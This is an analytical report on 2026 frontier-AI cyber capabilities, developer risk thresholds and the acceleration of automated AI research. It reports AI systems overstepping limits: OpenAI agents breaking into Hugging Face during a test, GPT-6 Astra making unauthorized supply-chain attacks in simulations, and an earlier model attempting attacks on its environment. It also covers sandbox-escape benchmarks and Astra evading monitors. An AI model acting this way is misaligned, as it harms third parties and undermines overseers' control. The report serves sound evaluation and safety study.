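Another of Anthropic's tests gives credit for partial success. Anthropic runs models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, about twice as many. At the most serious level, complete control of the program, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten. The size of the gap between the two models therefore depends on which level is compared. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding,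 reasoning and autonomy.

The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Anthropic's partners found a great many flaws with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were searching much harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. They had already used other AI scanners, which suggests that earlier models had found most of curl's detectable flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploits, but that its advantage in discovery was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

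### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using results from OpenAI's system card and from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security firm that OpenAI invited to test the model.

| Test | Task | Sol | Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 1.2 |
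| CyScenarioBench | Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking out of software meant to contain the model | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.9 |
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% | 4.0 |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% | 0.0 |

The two largest gains are also the least reliable. If Sol had solved three Sandbox Bench challenges instead of one, the gain would have been 1.7. On SRE-Bench, Astra failed only about two of the 262 problems, and six failures would have reduced the gain to 3.0. FrontierCyber is the most informative of the five because it has many problems, it uses real products, and both scores are well below the maximum.

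Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Sol's success rate rose slightly with predicted difficulty, and Astra's was higher on Hard than on Medium, so the labels seem to describe difficulty for people more than difficulty for models.

Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. This is only slightly reassuring, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

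OpenAI distrusts Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from memory and used that. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary source. OpenAI says this was still much better than Sol, and that during the test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have recalled from memory.

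Most of these tests are too new to check for a trend, because OpenAI has published scores for only one earlier model. CyScenarioBench comes closest to allowing such a check, since Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had scored 0%. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% in April 2026, and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. Extending a line through those last two scores in log-odds predicts a little under 50% by September. Astra scored 59%, two or three months ahead of that trend.

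A trend line based on two points and ten scenarios is very uncertain. Still, Sol scored slightly below Mythos Preview, so Astra was a huge advance for OpenAI but a more ordinary one for the industry.

### More successes, and cheaper ones

Astra completed more of the CyScenarioBench scenarios than Sol, and did so more reliably. Sol completed six of the ten scenarios at least once, and Astra completed nine. Sol's average success rate of 27% across all ten works out to about 45% on the six it completed, compared with about 66% for Astra on its nine.

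Irregular also estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Even without any new ability, someone with a fixed budget could therefore afford about three times as many successes. But the lower cost wouldn't by itself make a previously impossible target achievable, and a threshold based on what a model can do may not account for it.

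Gains in efficiency are hard to separate completely from gains in success. On ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, OpenAI limits the number of tokens, and Astra's lead over Sol was especially large on shorter runs. A model that needs fewer tokens finishes more tasks before the limit, so greater efficiency raises its number of successes. Without a limit, the gap in success might be smaller, but it might also be larger, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing.

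### Restricted releases and the August pause

Anthropic made the year's first big decision without a cyber threshold in its policy. In April, it limited Mythos Preview to a chosen group of technology and security companies, under a program called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's skill with exploits a "step-change" and one of the main reasons for the restriction.

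OpenAI had treated its models as reaching its High threshold in cyber since February 2026, adding filters and other safeguards with each launch. On August 6, its staff concluded from early tests that they could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold, and the company announced this the next day. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

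The threshold caused only part of the slowdown. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running ExploitGym. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so a model below that threshold had already caused the kind of incident that the stricter controls are meant to prevent.

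In response to the Critical warning, OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, isolated its testing environments and strengthened the protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, having previously required this only for training and tests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

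OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Only a small group of testers got access for advanced security work at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Ordinary users got a version with stronger refusals, which turned down 91.5% of requests in a test of known tricks for getting harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol.

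It is harder to tell how well the controls on Astra's own behavior work. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra impossible or very difficult tasks with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But AISI reported in late September that Astra made unauthorized attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models in its simulations. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try, which weakens one of the protections OpenAI had just expanded.

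### How much of the Critical definition Astra met

The published tests can't show that Astra met the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about novel attacks, because none of them measures novelty and CyScenarioBench doesn't establish that its targets are hardened. OpenAI's explanation on September 1 follows the other part of the definition, which requires functional zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

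The main evidence comes from two tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, then intervened only for safety and to check results. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to develop an attack that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, which targeted the core of an operating system, Astra found a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

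These results clearly satisfy "zero-day" and "functional", and mostly satisfy "without human intervention", although a person noticed the missing protections and set the next task. Results on one browser and one operating system less clearly satisfy "many". Irregular also reports successful attacks on phones, databases and browsers, but none on a fully hardened target, and its browser test ran with the sandbox switched off. The definition also mentions exploits "of all severity levels", but OpenAI doesn't report results by severity.

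Irregular and OpenAI seem to disagree about hardened targets, but they may have tested different things. OpenAI let Astra run for a day or more with up to 64 copies working together, and Irregular doesn't report comparable details. The two may also mean different things by "hardened". Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI is withholding the product names until the makers fix the flaws.

On a strict reading of the definition, the published evidence falls slightly short. OpenAI was still right to apply the threshold, since a model that can defeat a current browser and an operating system unaided can probably defeat other such targets too. But OpenAI reached its verdict by judging how far those two successes would generalize, rather than by observing a jump. It published no results for Sol on the same two tests, so those tests can't show how much changed between the models.

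Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had built a browser attack that escaped the sandbox and had gained full control of operating systems without human help. The conditions were different, and Anthropic wasn't judging the model against OpenAI's definition. Even so, a model would quite possibly have met that definition five months before OpenAI first applied it.

### A jump, or a steady trend crossing a line

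The best evidence that 2026 brought a real jump comes from exploits in April. Anthropic's count of successful exploits rose from 2 to 181 within a few months, Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, and AISI found it well above a trend that was already fast. AISI called the April gains among the largest it had seen since it began testing in 2023. These organizations used different tests and all found a jump, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain it.

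The case for a steady trend is that models had been getting better at every part of this work for years. Opus 4.6 could already build crude exploits, the early version of Mythos Preview advanced through AISI's network at close to the previous rate, and GPT-5.5 was only three months ahead on Epoch AI's index. A complete attack requires every step to work, so the number of complete attacks can stay near zero while the underlying skills improve. On this view, models eventually became good enough to complete whole attacks, and people noticed this more than the gradual improvement that led to it.

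The case for a jump is stronger for exploits in April, because a steady trend doesn't explain why Mythos Preview was also above trend on indexes that include partial progress. But a seven-month lead is a modest jump, since it means only that a model expected in November arrived in April. The evidence of a jump is weaker for Astra. Its gains over Sol were large, but it was only slightly ahead of the trend on the one test with comparable scores from other companies.

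None of these results show a jump at OpenAI's Critical threshold. The clearest jump came in April, when OpenAI was still rating its own models High, and it was in a model from a company with no cyber threshold.

### Attacks and patches in the real world

If danger jumped in 2026, real attacks should eventually show it, but little evidence about them has been published. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says that until 2025, criminals and spies mostly used language models as assistants, for tasks such as writing better phishing messages and developing malware faster. It describes a shift since then "from assistant to operator", in which models carry out more of the attack themselves.

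Figures for all attacks, with or without AI, can't yet confirm a jump. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, cites Verizon's 2026 report on more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of them and by using stolen credentials such as passwords in 13%. Verizon found that flaws had overtaken credentials as the leading way in. This is consistent with exploits becoming easier to produce, but Verizon had published its figures by June, so they can reflect little or nothing of what happened after April. Clyde & Co expects AI's most immediate effect to be more, faster and better attacks of existing kinds.

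Defenders' records show a much clearer jump. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organizations in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing paid for much of the searching, so the increase does not necessarily reflect a jump in the model's skill at finding flaws.

Those disclosures make software safer only once people install the fixes. Until then, a published fix can help attackers work out the flaw. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, the model built complete attacks from eight of them. The company's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off. A hospital that updates its computers every three months could become less safe for a while as its suppliers find more flaws, even if nobody releases a better model.

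The restrictions on the best models also give defenders only months of extra time. AISI found that open models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber. In July, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated network in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

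## Autonomy and automated AI research: thresholds set on a rate of progress

Developers also set thresholds for AI research, because a model that helps build better models faster could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Unusually, several of these thresholds depend on whether AI progress has sped up since a company began using a model, so no task score can show whether the model has crossed them.

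Whether a threshold like this is crossed depends on the company as much as on the model. The same model could double the pace of research at a company with spare chips for experiments but make little difference at one without them. If progress later slowed, the first company could fall back below the threshold even with a more capable model than the one it had when it crossed.

### The current definitions

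The table compares the thresholds of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Threshold | Condition | Point of comparison | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, stealth and situational awareness TCL | The model understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None | Regular assessments of the remaining risk |
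| Google DeepMind, acceleration CCL | Use of the model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation CCL | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Roughly the team's full cost | As for acceleration, but security level 4 |
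| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers | Up to five times the cost of the staff | Logging of all critical development work; ambitious security research; outside review of risk reports |
| Anthropic, doubling | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | As for replacement |
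| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | The pace in 2024 | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds with different cost limits. If a research engineer costs $1 million a year, a model that did the job for $5 million would meet Anthropic's limit, while Google DeepMind's would require a price close to $1 million. But Anthropic's threshold requires models to replace the entire research staff, while Google DeepMind's requires them to automate "any team", which could mean every team or just one.

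Google DeepMind says it may use its own research progress as evidence for the acceleration and automation levels. Attackers trying to misuse a model might work harder than the company's testers to bring out its abilities, but Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. What its staff achieve with a model is therefore a fair guide to what others could achieve. This is a good argument, and it avoids much of the elicitation problem.

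The stealth level depends on what Google DeepMind can't rule out, so a better test could move a model back below it. Some of the relevant abilities have risen sharply in OpenAI's models. In AISI tests reported in OpenAI's system card for Astra, the model followed instructions about the content of its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol, a gain of 2.7 in log-odds. Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems without written reasoning was 31 minutes, up from less than four. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and did not test whether the model evades monitors.

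### From self-replication to the pace of research

Early autonomy thresholds covered models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running. Anthropic downgraded its threshold after deciding that these abilities, at the level it first considered, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI had a broader category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it kept thresholds for self-improvement but moved self-replication to a list of topics for further research, because it thought the threat models were not mature enough.

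Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research, and the upper was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic has since dropped the lower level, although it says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds. It revised its definition again in April and July 2026, and admitted in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

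Under Anthropic's July revision, AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress does not cross the threshold. Suppose good ideas became so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI tools brought it back up. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, yet progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it also means that a company could come to rely on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

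### Why doubled progress means 81×

Anthropic defines doubled progress as achieving in one year what would take two years at the baseline rate. In its example, compute grows 3× in a normal year and better methods make each unit of compute 3× as effective, so effective compute grows 9×. Over two normal years, it would grow 81×. Doubled progress therefore means an 81× gain in one year, rather than 18×, because the gains compound.

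AI research tools mostly improve methods, because they can't quickly build more chip factories. If compute still grows 3× a year, doubling the overall rate of progress would require methods to improve 27× a year. At their old rate of 3× a year, methods would take three years to improve that much (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so they would have to improve three times as fast.

Researchers' output would have to rise by even more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) of METR points out that finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally. If computing power for experiments doesn't change, the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of researchers' output. The table applies this model to Anthropic's example.

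| Researchers' output | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| 2 times baseline | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| 4 times baseline | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 9 times baseline | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Doubling researchers' output would thus speed up progress by only about a fifth. Anthropic similarly said of Mythos Preview that a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace of progress, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card.

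Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress would initially require four to nine times the output. After several months it would perhaps require ten times, because a company that finds ideas faster also runs out of easy ones sooner. These figures depend heavily on the assumed square-root relationship between output and progress. If experiments matter less than Cotra assumes, a smaller gain in output would be enough.

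### Estimates of researchers' output

Researchers' output is hard to measure. METR has run trials comparing how fast software developers work with and without AI, but it reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). The trials probably lost the developers whom AI helps most, which would make the measured speed-up too small.

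Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that research output also rose eightfold. But if the code was as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Based on the table above, only doubling output would leave progress well short of Anthropic's threshold.

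Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. Cotra cites informal reports of a roughly twelvefold speed-up from the company's internal models. People are poor judges of their own speed-up, though. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, because it relied on a small staff survey with overly coarse questions and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

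### Time horizons and what they leave out

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress towards automated research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, using mostly software tasks. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

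Measured in doublings, the pace has therefore almost doubled. But the faster trend began in 2024, when AI could help researchers much less. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had already found tenfold yearly growth and linked it to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The pace of AI progress can apparently double without much automation of research, so Anthropic's threshold needs a condition about the cause of a speedup.

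Horizons are also getting harder to measure. Timing people on longer tasks takes more days and money, and the tasks that a computer can mark are also the easiest to train models on. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks may still be unable to choose which projects of that length are worth doing.

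### OpenAI's debugging test

OpenAI faces the same problem with its self-improvement tests. It replaced its older ones because models were saturating one of them and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. The main new test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), a meaningful improvement on Sol but still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

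Each bug counts for 2.4 percentage points. Astra would have needed one more bug to reach a cut-off of 80%, or five more to reach 90%. With so few bugs, the score also has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

The other tests cover parts of research that a computer can score, such as writing faster code for OpenAI's chips, training a small language model quickly, and improving an existing model in five hours on a single chip. Astra beat Sol at training the small model, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't show Astra can plan and run training at the largest scale. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the High threshold for self-improvement.

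The High threshold describes how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers compared with 2024, and none of these tests measures that. If Kwa is right, by mid-2026 models were already helping Anthropic's researchers about as much as an extra engineer for each of them would have. OpenAI's researchers may not have gained as much, but a direct estimate of their output would still be better evidence than a score on bugs, and OpenAI's definition seems to call for one.

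### Anthropic's pace in 2026

Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up in April, 1.86 to 4.3, is mostly above two. But Anthropic attributed the speed-up to particular advances that people had made without much help from AI, according to a passage of the Mythos Preview system card quoted by the Hacker News user andsoitis. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

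By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its public Risk Report that month, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The company kept its risk rating at low, and its best task-based tests were saturated.

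METR reviewed both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR called the early warning threshold.

METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Its staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they wouldn't be surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

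The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

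METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

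Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue along a steeper line.

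In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra argues that it already has. That reading is reasonable because the policy requires only a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, and a plausible link to automation. Someone who insisted on a central estimate of at least 2.0 could still argue that Anthropic has not met the threshold.

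### Confirming a rate after the fact

Developers can test a model's biology knowledge in an afternoon, but they need months of results to establish a rate of progress. If a company doubles its pace, after one month it is only one month ahead of its old trend, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between models. After a year it is a year ahead, and the change is much clearer. METR's estimate compares the twelve months to October 2026 with the period before, so if the doubling was real, Anthropic had already made about an extra year of progress by the time METR published.

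The delay matters more when progress is faster. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times the normal pace for several months. Three months at that pace would produce fifteen months' worth of normal progress before OpenAI could confirm that it should have stopped. OpenAI therefore calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. Anthropic's use of the word "expect" similarly lets the company act on a forecast.

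However, such forecasts have been unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Two, five or "substantially"

The companies are worried about much the same thing, but Anthropic set its threshold at a doubled rate of progress, OpenAI chose a fivefold rate, and Google DeepMind gave no number. Because progress compounds, the gap between two and five is larger than it looks. In Anthropic's example, where normal progress is 9× a year, doubling the pace gives 81× a year (9²), while a fivefold pace gives about 59,000× (9⁵). None of the frameworks gives evidence that the danger changes sharply at either threshold.

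It's also unclear what "twice as fast" means for capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, meaning no scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement. If a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight at regular intervals, progress is steady when measured in doublings, but its pace in hours doubles at every step.

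Anthropic's definition partly avoids this problem. If the old trend would have produced a certain model in two years and the company builds an equally good one in one year, the rate of progress has doubled on any scale. But someone has to estimate where the old trend would have gone, and that estimate depends on the scale, because a trend that is a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

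Two is still a sensible number to choose. A much smaller acceleration would be hard to tell apart from noise, and waiting for a much larger one would leave less time to respond. But the exact threshold can't matter much, because there is no plausible reason to think an acceleration of 1.97 is meaningfully less dangerous than one of 2.03. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private August report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

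A real boundary may lie nearby, at the point where faster research produces AI that speeds up research even more. Anthropic includes this in its definition by asking whether the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. But the answer depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. This feedback could in principle start when research is moving at 1.5 times the old pace, or still not have started at three times.

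To look for that point, a developer would have to track whether the speed-up itself keeps growing. Published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose this autumn. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own estimate went from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7, and METR's estimate in November was 1.9. But the last increase came from adding newer internal models to the same trend line, so the rising estimates could just as easily reflect better evidence of a steady doubling as a pace that was still increasing.

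## How smooth gains in capability can produce a sudden rise in danger

The danger from a model can rise steeply even when its capabilities improve steadily, because harm also depends on whether a whole attack works, how many people could attempt it, how often they could try, how soon a better model arrives and how well the targets are defended. Each of these factors can cause a steep rise, but only under certain conditions.

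### Chains of steps

Suppose restoring an antique clock takes 20 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins the clock. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others went, the first two both succeed with probability p × p, and all 20 succeed with probability p²⁰. A task of n such steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table shows the chance of success for 20 steps, first under these assumptions and then under different ones.

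| Success at each step | All 20 steps, no retries | One retry allowed at each step | One step stuck at 5%, no retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% | 0.07% |
| 85% | 4% | 63% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 1.9% |

In the second column, each five-point gain in the success rate per step roughly triples the number of finished clocks. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, these numbers would form a fairly straight line with no jump. But two-thirds of the extra clocks come with the last gain, and if these were attacks, the harm would depend on how many succeeded. Harm can therefore rise suddenly and still be predictable.

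Retries help a lot, because a step with one retry fails only if both tries fail. Its chance of success rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)². Success at the whole task still rises steeply, but it does so at weaker models. As p goes from 60% to 70% to 80%, success at the whole task goes from 3% to 15% to 44%. Retrying a step only works if the person notices the mistake. Someone can also repeat the whole task, and at a 1% success rate, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. That many attempts may be practical for a computer attack that takes an hour, but not for laboratory work that takes weeks.

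The last column describes a task with one physical step that AI doesn't improve. The whole task can't succeed more than 5% of the time, however good the model gets at the other 19 steps. The laboratory trial with novices, in which AI helped much less than it did in written tasks, suggests that biology has bottlenecks like this. The cap keeps the danger low, but success still rises 26-fold from the top row to the bottom. If something other than AI raised the physical step's success rate from 5% to 95% once models had reached the bottom row, success on the whole task would jump from 1.9% to 36% without any new model.

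### Whether real failures follow the formula

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the model's accuracy on each step. At a 50% success rate, a model that gets 90% of steps right can complete a task of about 7 steps, compared with 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would look saturated at 99%, just as the length of tasks the model could complete was starting to rise steeply.

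In one test, models had to keep a running total using a list that gave a number for each word. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. As a result, pⁿ, which assumes the same chance of success p on every turn, was too high an estimate of their chance of completing n turns without a mistake. Reasoning models didn't become more error-prone after seeing their own mistakes. A change in how models work can therefore lengthen the tasks they can do by much more than a short test would suggest.

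What happens in realistic tasks is less clear. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that models have a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis suggested that the failure rate falls as a task continues. If so, very long attacks would succeed more often than a constant rate predicts.

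Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that time-horizon curves can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, models will keep passing the easy ones at lengths where they fail the hard ones. The average failure rate will then appear to fall with time, even if it doesn't fall within any single task. METR's original data already contained a hint of such a mixture. A constant failure rate implies that a model's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be between a sixth and a quarter.

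Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's repeated runs at the same task all passed or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the outcomes had been independent. A score of 50% on a set of attacks may therefore mean that half the attacks work nearly every time, rather than that each attack works half the time. In that case, a particular attack could go from almost never working to almost always working between one model and the next, while the average score rose smoothly.

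Zhao's analysis of the repeated runs found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task, and for five leading models in an older set of METR's data, it suggested that they rise. That result depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths, many times each. For attacks, evaluators could also start a model at each step with the earlier steps already done correctly, multiply the success rates, and compare the product with the success rate of full runs. If full runs succeeded much more often, either the model would be recovering from its mistakes or the same strengths would be helping it at every step.

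### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same formula is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's examples, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, then improve sharply. Versions of GPT-3 could hardly add and subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). No version of GPT-3 beat chance on a test of word meanings in context, but Google's much larger PaLM did. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

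Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the score is roughly p⁵. As p rises, that score stays near zero at first and then climbs quickly. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers instead, performance improved smoothly. They also used more test questions and found that the smaller models scored above zero even under the all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

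In an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about larger models gaining capabilities unpredictably. This went further than the evidence allowed. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains, but didn't think it explained everything. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

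Later experiments have found that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found that certain abilities appear once a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a particular level, and that this tipping point remains under smoother scoring.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, those that could handle longer sums than they had trained on and those that couldn't. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score. The share of successful models rose gradually with model size, so the odds of learning the skill changed smoothly even though each model either had it or didn't.

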